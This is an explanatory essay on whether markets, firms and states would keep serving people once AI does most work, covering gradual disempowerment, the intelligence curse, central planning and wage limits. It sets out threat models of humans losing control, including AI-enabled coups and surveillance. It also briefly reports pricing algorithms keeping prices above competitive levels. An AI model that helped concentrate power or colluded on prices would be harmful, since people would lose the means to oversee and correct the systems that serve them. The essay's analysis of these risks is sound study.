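# Can economic incentives keep institutions serving people when machines produce most of the value?

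## Why institutions serve people, and what machine production would change

Firms, markets and governments serve people partly because of law, custom and the decency of those who run them, and partly because they need people. A firm needs workers and customers, and a government needs taxpayers, soldiers and, in a democracy, voters. A firm or government that neglects people therefore tends to suffer for it. Machines that produce goods, services and decisions better than people do would weaken that need. Artificial intelligence (AI) has made this prospect concrete enough that economists, political scientists and AI researchers now debate how much institutions' good conduct depends on needing people, and whether law and policy could replace that need with another incentive.

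### Institutions, incentives and agency

An institution is a lasting set of rules and organisations that structures how people deal with one another, such as a market, firm, court or state. An incentive is a reward or penalty that gives someone a reason to take or avoid an action. Institutions influence behaviour in large part by changing people's incentives rather than their character. Chai (2026), in *Alignment as Institutional Design*, gives the example of property rights, which leave people as greedy as before but make theft a worse option than trade.

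Agency is a person's ability to set aims and act on them with effect. Income helps, since money buys time and options, but a person can have either one without much of the other. A smallholder with little cash may decide what to plant, when to sell and whom to hire, while the manager of a chain store earns several times as much and decides almost nothing. *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) describes such a case from the 1980s. The bakery chain Mrs. Fields Cookies ran its shops through a computer system at headquarters, which set the times for mixing and baking, the varieties to push and when to hand out free samples. Co-founder Debbi Fields said the manager's responsibility was "to execute the plan – not to plan". A monthly payment from the state can make up for a lost wage, but it does not by itself restore a person's power to make decisions.

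### How a market turns self-interest into service

A customer might pay four dollars for a cup of coffee because she wants it more than anything else she could get for the money. The café owner wants her four dollars and so has to sell something she will come back for, which takes beans, a machine and somebody to work it. The roaster wants the café's order, the exporter wants the roaster's, and the farmer picks only ripe cherries because the exporter pays more for them. Nobody along the chain has to care about the customer, because each seller only has to satisfy the next buyer, using money that originally comes from her.

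*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) also uses coffee as an example, and adds that consumers have money to spend mainly because they can do useful work. The four dollars for the coffee came from a wage. By the paper's figures, consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the American economy and pay for work about 60 per cent, so people are both the buyers and the labour in most transactions.

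The chain also fails people, in ways economists have long documented. It does not respond to people who want coffee but have no money. A farmer who can sell to only one exporter has to accept that exporter's price. Villagers downstream of a coffee mill drink its waste water, though they have no part in the sale. Kulveit and colleagues concede that the coffee trade has such problems, and they point out that markets contain no ethical prohibitions of their own, since human demand also sustains human trafficking. Markets therefore serve people who have something to sell and money to spend, within rules that somebody outside the market enforces.

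### Explicit control and implicit alignment

Kulveit and colleagues describe two ways that people influence institutions. Explicit control is influence people exert on purpose, by voting, buying, striking, suing or regulating. Implicit alignment is the tendency of institutions to serve people because they cannot run without people's work and thought. "Alignment" here means how far a system gives people what they want, which does not imply that the system is just.

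States are the clearest example. Drawing on the historical sociologist Charles Tilly, Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments built schools and widened political rights partly because they needed educated workers, tax revenue and motivated soldiers. Even a dictator needs people to staff the security services. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that readers will underrate this dependence on people because no one has ever seen a state or an economy without it.

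The two kinds of influence, explicit control and implicit alignment, overlap. A strike is a deliberate act, but it works only if the employer cannot run the plant without the strikers. A boycott works only if the boycotters' money matters to the seller, and a court's order depends on officials who will carry it out. Replacing people with machines would therefore weaken some explicit control as well as implicit alignment, even if people kept the legal right to strike or sue.

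Being needed does not guarantee good treatment, however. Plantation owners badly needed labour, and they took it by force. People benefit from being needed to the extent that they can withhold what others need, by quitting, emigrating or refusing to serve. Implicit alignment therefore explains only part of why modern institutions serve people, because the rights that let people walk away also contribute. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge the horrors of the past but argue that even the worst systems relied on human beings, which left people some influence and meant that a system which failed to meet basic human needs would eventually collapse. If machines fully replaced people, a system could fail to meet those needs and still survive.

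### Three meanings of "machines outperform markets"

The phrase "machines outperform markets" covers three claims that need different evidence.

- **Replacement.** Markets go on much as before and machines take over the work inside them. Coffee still has a price, but a robot picks it and software manages the café.
- **Planning.** Machines coordinate production better than prices do, so that a central authority could decide where the coffee should go without finding out what anyone would pay for it.
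- **Machine trade.** Prices and contracts persist, but machines do most of the buying and selling.

Prices can keep working as usual when machines replace workers. In the coffee chain, the barista loses the wage, but the roaster still sells to anyone with four dollars. If the owners of the machines have that money and the former barista doesn't, the chain will supply what the owners want. Earlier inventions took over narrow tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved on to others. Kulveit and colleagues, following the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, think that AI could compete across nearly all cognitive work, which would leave people much less to move on to. They add that people might keep a comfortable income from shares or state payments and still lose almost all influence over economic decisions.

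### Planning, and the knowledge that prices carry

The idea that a planner could do better than prices is about a century old. *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (2026) traces the dispute over it to Ludwig von Mises, who argued that common ownership of factories and machinery would abolish the market prices people need to compare production plans. Oskar Lange answered that a planning board could find workable prices by trial and error, revising them whenever shortages or surpluses appeared.

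Hayek (1945) argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* that no single mind ever has all the facts about resources, techniques and wants. If one did, working out the best use of resources would be a problem of logic. Much of what matters is knowledge of particular circumstances, such as a machine standing idle, a surplus of stock or a cargo ship about to sail half empty. Such knowledge cannot reach a central board as statistics, because statisticians have to lump together things that differ in place and quality, and the decision may depend on those differences. So the decision has to rest with the "man on the spot".

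He in turn knows little about the rest of the economy, and prices help make up for this. In Hayek's example, a tin mine closes or someone finds a new use for the metal. The price rises, and tens of thousands of users economise on tin, look for substitutes and then for substitutes for the substitutes. Hardly any of them know which event raised the price, and they do not need to. *The Ethical Knowledge Gap* (2026), in its summary of Hayek, notes that the mechanism requires competition and property rights, among other things.

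Computers renewed the planners' hopes. According to Cosmos Institute's *AI won’t fix central planning*, Victor Glushkov proposed a nationwide computer network to the Soviet authorities in 1962, and Lange later described the market as "a computing device of the pre-electronic age". But faster calculation does not overcome Hayek's objection that the facts never reach the centre.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig argue that AI bears directly on this complaint. It can turn local know-how into data that a firm can copy and move, and it can increase the amount of information that one decision-maker can handle. Their model has a headquarters and two local managers, such as the managers of two cafés in a chain. Each café needs its premises and equipment as well as its manager's knowledge of the neighbourhood, and produces nothing if either is missing. Contracts cannot specify every useful effort in advance,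 so how much effort each party puts in depends on what it can claim when they divide the proceeds, which depends on what it owns.

Suppose first that the manager cannot pass on her knowledge. If headquarters owns the ovens, a manager who falls out with it leaves with nothing she can use, so she has less reason to study local tastes. Headquarters' own incentives do not improve, because the ovens are useless to it without her. Local ownership therefore produces more, which is Hayek's conclusion restated in terms of contracts.

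Now let AI extract the knowledge from sales records and transcripts, so that headquarters can own that as well. Write λ for the factor by which running the cafés jointly multiplies the return on a manager's extra effort, and α for the fraction of the ordinary return that she would still get working alone. The model divides the proceeds by the Shapley value, a rule that pays each party its average contribution over all the orders in which the parties might join. Under that rule the manager's pairing with headquarters has a weight of one sixth, and her option of going it alone a weight of one half. Central ownership gives her the stronger incentive when λ/6 is greater than 1/6 + α/2, or:

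λ > 1 + 3α

Headquarters always has more reason to invest when it owns more, so this condition is enough to make central ownership better. If a manager could get a fifth of the return on her own, joint running has to raise the return by more than 60 per cent, but if she could get nothing, any increase is enough.

The second channel concerns scale. In a chain of N identical cafés, of which headquarters can keep track of only K, the condition becomes:

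λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

If there are 100 cafés, headquarters can follow only ten of them, and α is still one fifth, joint running would have to multiply returns by about 12. If headquarters could follow all 100, that threshold would drop to about 1.2.

The chain in this story had to bargain with the manager because she knew things that nobody else could know. Once software holds the same knowledge, the chain needs her less, and she loses some of her bargaining power. Dispersed knowledge has been a source of bargaining power for ordinary people as well as a reason for having markets.

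Brynjolfsson and Hitzig offer Mrs. Fields and Walmart as early evidence. Walmart linked its stores to headquarters by satellite from 1987 and let central managers choose what each store stocked. The four largest American retailers had less than 15 per cent of the retail trade in the 1970s and have over 40 per cent now. This increase fits the model, but most of it came before modern AI and may have other causes, so the figures cannot show how strong the effect of AI will be. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig acknowledge that past trends may not predict what more powerful AI will do. They write that AI "can shift" the best place for control in the abstract on their publisher's page, but wrote "shifts" in their September 2025 draft.

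In his reply to the chapter, *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, Goldfarb thinks the knowledge could just as well move from the centre to local businesses. Franchise headquarters have their own tacit knowledge of marketing and supply chains, and a restaurant owner with good AI could forecast demand and manage stock without headquarters. Online platforms such as Shopify already supply small sellers with logistics and analytics while leaving business decisions to them. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that this can happen, but they expect the centre to keep its advantage wherever local decisions depend heavily on one another. They also list limits on centralisation, including rare situations with little data to learn from, delays in communication, and laws that require a human decision.

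Goldfarb also doubts that a model of the firm can support conclusions about command economies, and he seems right about this. Walmart plans a great deal internally, but it buys from suppliers at negotiated prices and sells to people who can shop elsewhere. The model gives a reason to expect larger firms with weaker local managers, but it does not describe an economy without prices.

*Crisis without Collapse* (2026) presents an objection to going that far. An AI planner would learn what people want from records of the choices they made under prices, when having one thing meant giving up another. Without prices, there would be no new records of this kind. The planner could ask people directly, but free requests reveal little about how much anyone wants something, and charging for requests would bring prices back. The paper presents this as an argument, not a proof, and says a working method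 of getting people to reveal their preferences without binding constraints on what they can have would defeat it.

If somebody found such a method, the planner would know what people want but would still need a reason to provide it. In the coffee chain, the customer's payment both registers her want and rewards whoever satisfies it. A planner that learned her wants from sensors would receive no such reward, so elections, law or some other arrangement would have to supply the motive.

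### When machines do the buying and selling

Prices can also survive but stop reflecting what people want. In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh (2025) consider markets where people shop through AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision. No one can specify every preference, so the agents will make mistakes. In a large market, these mistakes cancel out if they are random and independent of one another. But if the agents share a bias towards certain marketplaces, or if a third party manipulates them, prices drift away from what people want. Independence looks like a strong assumption when many agents run on the same few models.

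Hadfield and Koh report that sellers' pricing algorithms, acting independently, have learned to keep prices above the competitive level in both laboratory experiments and real markets. They also ask what would limit the size of a firm made of AI agents, since the usual limits, slow communication and employees who shirk, come from human workers. Without such limits, planning inside a few enormous firms could replace trade between machines.

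All of this still assumes that the agents are buying on behalf of people. Kulveit and colleagues imagine an economy where machines control their own resources and almost all activity goes to computing infrastructure and to ends that matter to no human. The chain of spending would then no longer start with a person.

### Redirecting an incentive

Redirecting an incentive changes what is profitable without changing people's motives. For example, a company that runs automated clinics might make most of its money by keeping patients coming back. A government could tax the repeat visits. Patients could own the company and collect the profit they generate. Courts could hold it liable for illnesses it failed to treat, an insurer could sign a contract that pays only for recoveries, or a legislature could forbid the worst practices. Each of these tools needs someone with the power and a reason to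 use it. Until now, part of that reason has come from institutions' dependence on people, which machines would reduce.

Timing matters because early choices can raise the cost of changing course later, an effect called path dependence. For example, a country that closes its nursing schools because machines can do the nursing will pay more to bring people back into nursing ten years later than it would have paid to keep them there.

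There are five positions on what to expect and what to do. The most pessimistic is that institutions will lose their incentive to serve people as machines take over human work, even if no one seizes power. Defenders of ownership and markets expect both to keep serving people, who would have influence through what they own and buy once their jobs no longer provide it. Some economists want to steer technology towards machines that make workers more productive, so that people stay needed. Advocates of public ownership or taxation would give everyone a claim on what the machines earn, whether or not anybody needs their work. Others would redesign markets and public decision-making around what people value, so that suppliers and officials gain when people's lives improve by their own standards.

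## The view that incentives will turn away from people

The most pessimistic of the five positions holds that institutions will stop serving people through ordinary commercial and political decisions that each make sense to whoever makes them. Two works from early 2025 make the case most fully. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) traces the process through the economy, culture and the state. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025), a series of essays, focuses on money and on what a government or firm gets back when it spends on a person.

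### Six claims

Gradual disempowerment is the slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and states as machines replace people in them, with no seizure of power by the machines. Kulveit and colleagues argue for it in six claims:

1. Economies, governments and other large social systems currently give people much of what they want, but nothing built into them guarantees it.
2. People keep these systems on course both through explicit control, such as voting, and through the implicit alignment that comes from being needed.
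3. As the systems come to need less human work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken, and what the systems produce may drift away from what people want.
4. Some systems already reward conduct that is bad for people, and AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. The systems depend on one another, so trouble in one makes trouble in the others worse.
6. If several of them drift at once, people will probably end up unable to command resources or affect what happens, and in the extreme case unable to keep themselves alive.

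All of this could happen even if every AI system did what its owner asked. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and one of the paper's co-authors, gave clickbait as an example when he spoke to 80,000 Hours in August 2025. Its producers know that it wastes viewers' time, and viewers often regret watching it, but anyone who makes something longer and more useful loses audience. If every producer had an obedient AI, the market would still pay for the same things, and producers would only become better at supplying them.

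The claim that present institutions serve people fairly well is more open to dispute than it looks. *Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2026 post, points out that the whole framework relies on institutions being aligned with people enough today to keep corrective feedback working. This objection complicates the forecast without making it more hopeful. If institutions are less aligned than Kulveit and colleagues suppose, people have less to lose, but they also start with weaker means of noticing and reversing a drift.

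### Four pressures on employers

Kulveit and colleagues name four reasons why firms would replace people even if nobody wanted that result.

Competitive pressure is the simplest reason incentives might turn away from people. CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of may be the hardest* illustrates it with an imaginary hammer manufacturer whose owner likes his workers and knows their families. A rival buys robots that make hammers faster and more cheaply. Most customers want the cheapest hammer and do not care who made it, so the owner has to replace his staff or close. Duvenaud thinks the pressure would also be moral, because once machines operate more safely than surgeons, a hospital that lets a person operate will look reckless, even if everyone is fond of human surgeons.

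The paper's second driver is scalability. People take years to train and nobody can copy them, whereas a firm can run another copy of an AI system for the cost of the computing. Drago and Laine add that investors currently struggle to turn money into talent, because good people are rare and hard to recognise, and many care more about their work than about what they are offered. An AI system that makes a research breakthrough has none of these drawbacks for investors, since anyone with enough computing power can run a copy.

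Gaps in regulation further favour AI over human workers. Employers of people must obey minimum wage and safety laws and pay social security contributions, while AI systems carry few equivalent obligations, and regulators may take years to close the gap. If a clerk and a program each cost 100 before tax, a 20 per cent payroll charge raises the clerk's cost to 120, so the employer has a reason to choose the program even if it does the job slightly worse.

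Anticipatory disinvestment can begin before the machines work. If firms, governments and students expect AI to take over a profession, they will spend less on training for it. A hospital group that expects software to read scans in eight years might train fewer radiologists now. It would then run short of radiologists and have to rely on the software sooner, whether or not the software was ready. This pressure seems the hardest of the four to correct, because a mistaken forecast can cause a shortage that appears to confirm it.

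Drago and Laine describe how these pressures could work through a large office-based firm, in a sequence they call pyramid replacement. The firm first hires fewer entry-level staff, because software does their tasks and a hiring freeze attracts less attention than redundancies. As the systems improve, the firm uses a recession or a poor quarter as an occasion to dismiss the remaining juniors. Managers go next, then senior staff, until only the top executives are left, and some boards might eventually replace them too. Drago and Laine say this last stage is the most speculative part of their account. They also expect regulation, unions, sceptical managers and high costs to make the sequence slower and uneven. But even the first stage has a lasting effect, because a firm that stopped hiring juniors ten years ago has few people of its own to promote.

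Under the principle of comparative advantage, two parties gain from trade even when one is better at everything, because the better one does well to concentrate on what it does best. An economist might therefore argue that people will always find some work at some wage. Duvenaud accepts the principle but thinks the costs of dealing with people could exceed the gain. Employers would not want to hire twelve-year-olds at a dollar an hour even if the law allowed it, and he expects machine-run firms to treat adults in much the same way. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, added that a person might slow the work down and introduce mistakes in offices and factories built around machines, so her labour would have negative value. Comparative advantage also does not guarantee that the wage will cover food and rent.

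People may not have to compete against AI working alone for some time. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI models in practice, argues that they will first compete against teams of people and AI assistants. During that stage, AI would appear to help workers, and it would actually help those on the winning teams.

### Relative and absolute disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people grow richer while their share of economic influence shrinks, from absolute disempowerment, in which people can no longer obtain what they need to live.

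A fall in people's share of income can become an absolute loss. Suppose the economy grows a hundredfold while the share of income that goes to people falls from 100 to 2 per cent. Their income has doubled, but machines, or organisations run by machines, now direct 98 per cent of spending. If the price of land, energy and food then rises tenfold because the machine economy uses the same inputs, people's doubled income buys only a fifth as much of them as before.

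Duvenaud expects goods and services to become much cheaper first, and people may live comfortably for a long time with little say in anything. He expects the danger to come later, once the machine economy has doubled enough times that some basic resource, perhaps land or power, runs short. People then have to bid for it against users that get far more output from it. He compares this with property taxes, which already push older owners out of houses larger than they need. Low wages could bring on the same problem sooner. Drago and Laine quote Matthew Barnett, who writes on the economics of AI and guesses that human wages have roughly a one in three chance of falling below subsistence before 2045, and a two in three chance before 2125.

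Duvenaud uses the English aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution to challenge the rival view that ownership and markets will protect people, who will own the machines and live off the profits. Aristocrats owned the land, had the political connections and often knew the new manufacturers personally, yet most of the new wealth went to others. As he understands it, they even finished slightly poorer in absolute terms. The case supports the prediction of relative loss quite well but is weak evidence for absolute loss, since aristocrats did not starve. Duvenaud concedes that he has no "slam-dunk story" for why people would fail to keep some small income forever.

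Loss of influence must also last to be the catastrophe that Kulveit and colleagues describe, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats this as a separate condition. People often delegate decisions while keeping ways to change the rules or take back authority. Their disempowerment becomes permanent only if they also lose every realistic way to restore their influence. Material comfort is not evidence that they still have one.

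### How the economy, culture and the state weaken one another's checks

People often use one institution to correct another. Voters can make a government restrain a polluting company, and a newspaper can turn voters against a corrupt government. If people lost economic influence, laws and public opinion could make up for it in the same way. Kulveit and colleagues argue that these connections between institutions can also work against people.

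Economic power can weaken the political and cultural checks on it. Firms that profit from replacing workers have a reason to spend some of the profit on lobbying and on winning over the public. If the rules shift in their favor, the firms earn more and can spend more. Meanwhile, the displaced workers have less money for campaigns and lawyers, and strikes no longer help them.

A state that draws its revenue mainly from AI companies has less reason to restrain them or to listen to citizens whose wages it does not tax. It could also use AI to watch people and shape what they read, which would make it harder for them to organise. Automating the police and army could make it easier to seize power. Duvenaud observes that someone who announces a coup on the radio today still has to persuade many soldiers, any of whom may refuse. If robots do the fighting, the plotters need to persuade only whoever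 controls the robots' software.

He also thinks that payments to people without work could turn the state against them. If a citizen's only income is a universal basic income, a regular payment from the state to everyone, she can get richer only by pressing the government for a larger share. Many people would have the time and motive to become full-time activists. Governments under this pressure would look for ways to insulate themselves, and those that failed might lose ground to those that succeeded. The reasoning is speculative, and retired people already live off public pensions and vote in large numbers without governments silencing them. But pensioners depend on a working population with which they share families and interests, and in Duvenaud's scenario nobody is left working.

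Culture matters to the argument because it shapes the preferences people act on when they vote and shop. Until now, ideas could spread only through human minds, and groups that adopted ruinous ones tended to shrink. Duvenaud's example is the Cathars, a medieval Christian sect that, as he describes it, rejected both violence and sex. Machines that write, argue and keep people company would let ideas spread regardless of how the people who hold them fare. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of otherwise critical notes, calls it "a great point" that culture has had to keep people economically productive and that this constraint would disappear once nobody needed their labour.

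*Memetic Capture* (2026) goes further and argues that the whole process starts with culture. Distorted values lead to bad politics, which leads to bad regulation of the economy. Bad regulation speeds up the adoption of AI, which distorts values again. The loop is plausible, but the evidence is thin. The paper cites only one work, from 2014, for its claim that recommendation algorithms have already changed election results and eroded trust in institutions. The process could also start elsewhere, since Kulveit and colleagues describe influence running in every direction.

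AI advisers could help people resist. An adviser that served its user faithfully could warn her that a policy would reduce her political influence, or that an app was manipulating her. Duvenaud calls this the biggest reason for hope, but he says it might fall short because people can all see a disaster coming and still fail to coordinate against it, as happened before the First World War. He adds that governments that already do not want AI to help terrorists may not want it to help organise an effective protest either. Officials might then have loyal advisers while everyone else had restricted ones.

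### Why income from AI weakens the case for investing in people

Drago and Laine reach a similar conclusion by asking why powerful organisations treat people well. They answer that people bring in money, as taxpayers or employees, and can threaten the position of those in charge by voting them out or revolting. A government that lives off taxes on work gains when its citizens become more productive, so it tends to build schools, roads and reliable courts. A software company that needs scarce engineers pays them high salaries and provides perks such as laundry service.

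They call the loss of these motives the intelligence curse, after the resource curse that economists and political scientists see in many countries rich in oil or minerals. A rentier state gets most of its income from a resource and little from taxing its people's work. Such states often neglect their people. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, resembles oil in that it requires enormous capital, is likely to belong to a few owners, and brings in revenue without needing the population.

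An invented example shows how the return disappears. Suppose that a government takes 30 per cent of wages in tax and can give a child extra schooling for 10. The schooling raises her lifetime wages by 40, so the treasury collects 12 and comes out 2 ahead. Then machines take over much of the work she trained for, and the same schooling raises her wages by only 10. The treasury collects 3 and loses 7. If t is the tax rate, G the gain in wages and C the cost, and interest is left aside, the schooling pays for itself when:

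t × G ≥ C

With a tax rate of 30 per cent and a schooling cost of 10, the wage gain has to be at least 33.3 for the treasury to break even. Schooling can therefore lose the treasury money while still being worthwhile overall. If the gain fell to 20, schooling would still produce twice what it cost, but the treasury would get back only 6. Raising the tax rate would not help if the gain were 10, because the government would have to take all of it to break even.

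If the same government received another 1,000 in taxes from AI companies, it could pay for the schooling many times over, but it would still lose 7 on each child. If it instead spent the 10 on a power line to a data centre, and this raised taxable profits by 50, it would collect 15. Income from machines makes schools easier to afford but gives the treasury no financial reason to build them. People who expect AI to produce enough wealth for everyone are describing what governments could afford, while Drago and Laine ask what would make governments spend that wealth on people.

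The calculation counts only revenue. Governments also pay for hospices, which return almost nothing to the treasury, because voters want them and many officials think it right to fund them. So the school example shows that governments would lose one motive for funding schools, and the outcome depends on how strong their other motives are.

Drago and Laine also expect rulers' fear of losing power to weaken, at least in autocracies. A regime with AI surveillance could spot nearly all serious threats early, and cheap armed drones might make uprisings hopeless. Even a ruler who gave way to a revolt and set up a welfare system could dismantle it later. They conclude that autocracies with labour-replacing AI would suffer the curse, and that a country probably has to be a democracy to escape it.

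They also think that this curse would be stronger than the resource curse it is modeled on. An oil state still needs people to run its ministries and army, and its oil will run out, which gives it a reason to develop other industries. AI could also do the ministries' work, and it does not run out.

A common objection is that people will always want some jobs done by people. Most parents, for example, would want a human teacher. Drago and Laine reply that this preference gives no one an incentive to pay for schools, because parents without wages cannot pay and the state gains nothing from paying for them. Likewise, a café cannot rely on customers who have lost their jobs. Drago and Laine expect firms to sell less to the public and more to one another and to governments, supplying energy, computing and land to whoever still has money. They say this production would serve states, which want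 territory and security, and wealthy owners, who have projects of their own, such as settling Mars.

The series' central essay, *Defining the Intelligence Curse*, proposes watching whether taxes on AI companies and their customers push rich countries towards the revenue shares that oil states get from oil. Oil provides about 30 per cent of state revenue in Norway and about 75 per cent in Saudi Arabia. By comparison, corporate taxes made up 11.5 per cent of government revenue in 2022 in the average member country of the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies. Drago and Laine think the curse will have begun if rich countries move towards figures like those of the oil states. The measure is useful because anyone can check it, although it would give a false alarm for Norway, which treats its people well.

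### What the argument needs, and what it can do without

Neither work's argument depends on a hostile AI. For Kulveit and colleagues, each small improvement in AI makes it worthwhile to replace a few more people, so their prediction requires no plot by machines or people and no sudden jump in what AI can do. This makes it harder to dismiss than stories of rebellion, but also harder to test, since no single event would refute it. Duvenaud thinks the most likely course is a mixture, in which people gradually lose touch with the state and the army until a coup or another sudden seizure of power becomes easy.

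The argument holds only if machines become better or cheaper than people at nearly all work, including new kinds of work that replace the old. If a large area of well-paid human work survived, the people doing it would keep their bargaining power, and the government would still have a financial reason to educate them.

The view also depends on the historical claim that institutions came to treat people well largely because they needed them. In Duvenaud's words, "Life can only get so bad when you're needed." Drago and Laine, more cautiously, list the moral and political ideas of the Enlightenment, growing wealth and the incentives of states as joint causes, and say that culture and institutions have a great deal of inertia. But they think incentives prevail in the long run because states compete. Their evidence includes a study by McInnes and colleagues on how technology limits the kinds of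 state that can survive. Bronze was so scarce that only a small elite could fight with it, and power became concentrated in that elite. Iron was plentiful enough to arm much of the population, and inequality fell. This example was chosen because it fits the theory, and it is weak evidence of how long a modern democracy could hold out against the same pressure. If laws and habits that arose for economic reasons can outlast those reasons, the view's conclusion no longer follows.

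Finally, the scenario requires that attempts to stop the process fail. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) thinks this is the scenario's weakest point. He argues that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes matters worse and describe a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He expects the path to branch or reverse, possibly after serious conflict, because real societies interpret what is happening to them, form movements and fight.

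Jedlička's criticism is partly unfair. Kulveit and colleagues do ask whether people would notice and coordinate, and they answer that pressure from the other systems would make this difficult. Their account of anticipatory disinvestment also describes beliefs shaping events, which he says they neglect. But he is right that they treat resistance as mostly failing and have no theory of when it succeeds. Success may depend on timing. A society that became alarmed early would have a far better chance, because workers who still run the ports and hospitals can force concessions that they could not win after machines had taken over.

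### No plan, and what the authors have added since

Kulveit and colleagues suggest ways of slowing the process but emphasise that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping it. They add that making each AI system do what its designers intend would not be enough. Drago and Laine are more hopeful and propose keeping people economically relevant and strengthening democratic institutions.

Kulveit has since made the political side of the argument more explicit. He told CBS News that states are less likely to be democratic once they no longer need their citizens as taxpayers and soldiers. He also said that people who simply compete with machines will probably lose, which implies that retraining alone is not enough. In his February 2026 essay *Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens*, he complains that economists writing about a world with AGI let the numbers change but assume that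 the structure of society stays much the same. He grants that this mostly worked for earlier technologies. If he is right about AGI, a model that takes courts and elections as given cannot show them weakening.

Duvenaud has developed the moral side of this view by imagining a family living in comfort on an acre of land, in a world where the same land and energy could support millions of digital minds that many people find more deserving. Keeping the family there might come to look selfish, and defending human privileges might become disreputable or even illegal. In December 2025, in the Future of Life Institute's *How Humans Could Lose Power Without an AI Takeover*, he discussed how property rights could erode and why aligning AI with human interests might become unpopular. According to Wiblin's summary of the earlier interview, Duvenaud puts the chance of "doom" by 2100, meaning the destruction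 of much of what humanity values, at 70 to 80 per cent. The figure is a personal judgement, and it seems a little inconsistent with his admission that people might well keep a small income indefinitely.

He thinks a good outcome would probably require strong coordination across the whole world. Scattered promises to protect people would not last, because somebody would always gain by taking the next piece of land. He finds worldwide coordination frightening too, since a badly designed global authority could become permanent. People have a lot of influence now but coordinate poorly. AI may make binding agreements much easier to reach, but perhaps only after people have lost the influence they would need to shape them.

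## The view that ownership and markets will keep serving people

Defenders of ownership and markets think machine production could put everyone in the position of a retired teacher who lives off a share fund she paid into with part of her salary. The companies in the fund don't need her labour, but she still receives dividends, and shops stock what she likes because her money is worth as much to them as anyone else's. In the same way, people would own and direct the machines, and firms would compete for the owners' spending.

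### Why owners might not need to work

Everything an economy sells becomes somebody's income, either as pay for work or as a return on property. If machines do all the work and have no right to own anything, all of that income goes to the people who own the machines. Tom Davidson builds much of his critique, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, on this point. He accepts that wages would disappear but finds no good explanation in Kulveit and colleagues' paper of how AI systems would come to own capital. Competition may push people to let AI run their businesses without supervision, but those people would still own the profits.

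Davidson doubts that AI systems would keep much of the money they earned, even though the law might one day let them earn it for themselves. Anyone with enough chips can run more copies of an AI worker, and competition between the copies would push their pay down towards the cost of running them, leaving them nothing to save. Governments could also tax their income at more than 50 per cent and pass the money to people. The argument from competition seems too strong, since companies in competitive industries sometimes earn more than their costs, reinvest the difference and grow.

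Owners would also remain a source of demand. Drago and Laine expect firms to sell more to one another and less to the public, but a company that sells chips to a robot maker still earns profits, which its shareholders can spend on houses, holidays and medicine. *The Future of Work and Capital* (2025), a theoretical study, argues that if human labour becomes nearly worthless, a universal basic income or progressive taxes on AGI will be necessary to keep up total spending. However, spending need not collapse if owners spend or invest the money that used to go on wages, though fewer people would be spending and shops would stock what those people wanted.

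All this depends on AI systems doing what their owners want. If they do, Davidson sees little to fear in handing decisions to them, because people are often selfish or incompetent and a well-aligned AI could manage their affairs better. He also thinks the few dozen people who run the leading governments and AI companies could stop any competition that was about to cost them their power, because they deal with one another repeatedly and would have truthful AI advisers. Since the change would be gradual, people could study it as it happened and respond. He guesses that if AI is aligned, everyone losing power is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

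But he concedes that economic power would become heavily concentrated, because only a small fraction of people own much capital. So his argument explains why somebody would stay in charge of the machines, but it is little reassurance to people who own no shares and whose work nobody needs.

The comparison with retirement has a similar weakness, because the teacher bought her shares with her wages. Trammell and Patel (2025) point out in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that people today save when young and live off their savings when old, and the capital they build up raises the next generation's wages. Full automation would end this cycle. A twenty-year-old with no salary could become an owner only through a gift, an inheritance or a public programme.

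### Comparative advantage with two goods

People who own nothing would still have their labour to sell. In *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, Benzell and Fradkin describe a common comparison between AGI dealing with people and people dealing with ants. Some argue from comparative advantage that even the ants would have something to offer, because a superior being can't use the time it spends on one task for another.

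Suppose that a machine and a person can each write reports or cook meals, at these rates:

| Output in one hour | Reports | Meals |
|---|---|---|
| Machine | 100 | 20 |
| Person | 1 | 2 |

The machine is better than the person at both cooking meals and writing reports. But the machine could write five reports in the time it takes to cook a meal, while the person could write only half a report in the time she takes to cook one. Suppose she and the machine's owner agree to trade two reports for each meal. In an eight-hour day she cooks 16 meals and receives 32 reports, when she could have written only 8 herself. The owner gives up 32 reports instead of the 80 he would lose if the machine cooked those meals, so both of them gain.

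The machine can cook a meal or write five reports in three minutes, so the owner would never trade more than five reports for a meal. The person cooks two meals an hour and can therefore earn at most ten reports, which the machine writes in six minutes. So an hour of her work can never be worth more than six minutes of the machine's.

If engineers then improve the machine until it can cook 200 meals an hour, the owner gives up half a report for each meal, just as she does, so neither gains by trading. Her hour is now worth only one report, although she cooks as well as before. Comparative advantage guarantees only that trade leaves her no worse off than working for herself, which is little help if she can no longer afford the kitchen and ingredients.

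### The price of computing as a limit on wages

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, derives a general version of this limit. He assumes that AGI can do every kind of valuable work with some finite amount of computing, and that the supply of computing keeps growing. If it takes α units of computing to replace an hour of someone's work, and each unit costs p, her hourly wage w is limited by:

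w ≤ α × p

Suppose a program can do an hour of a bookkeeper's work with 4 units of computing at 50 cents each. An employer then has no reason to pay a bookkeeper more than $2 an hour. That limit holds no matter how productive the rest of the economy becomes. A better program that needs only 2 units would lower it to $1.

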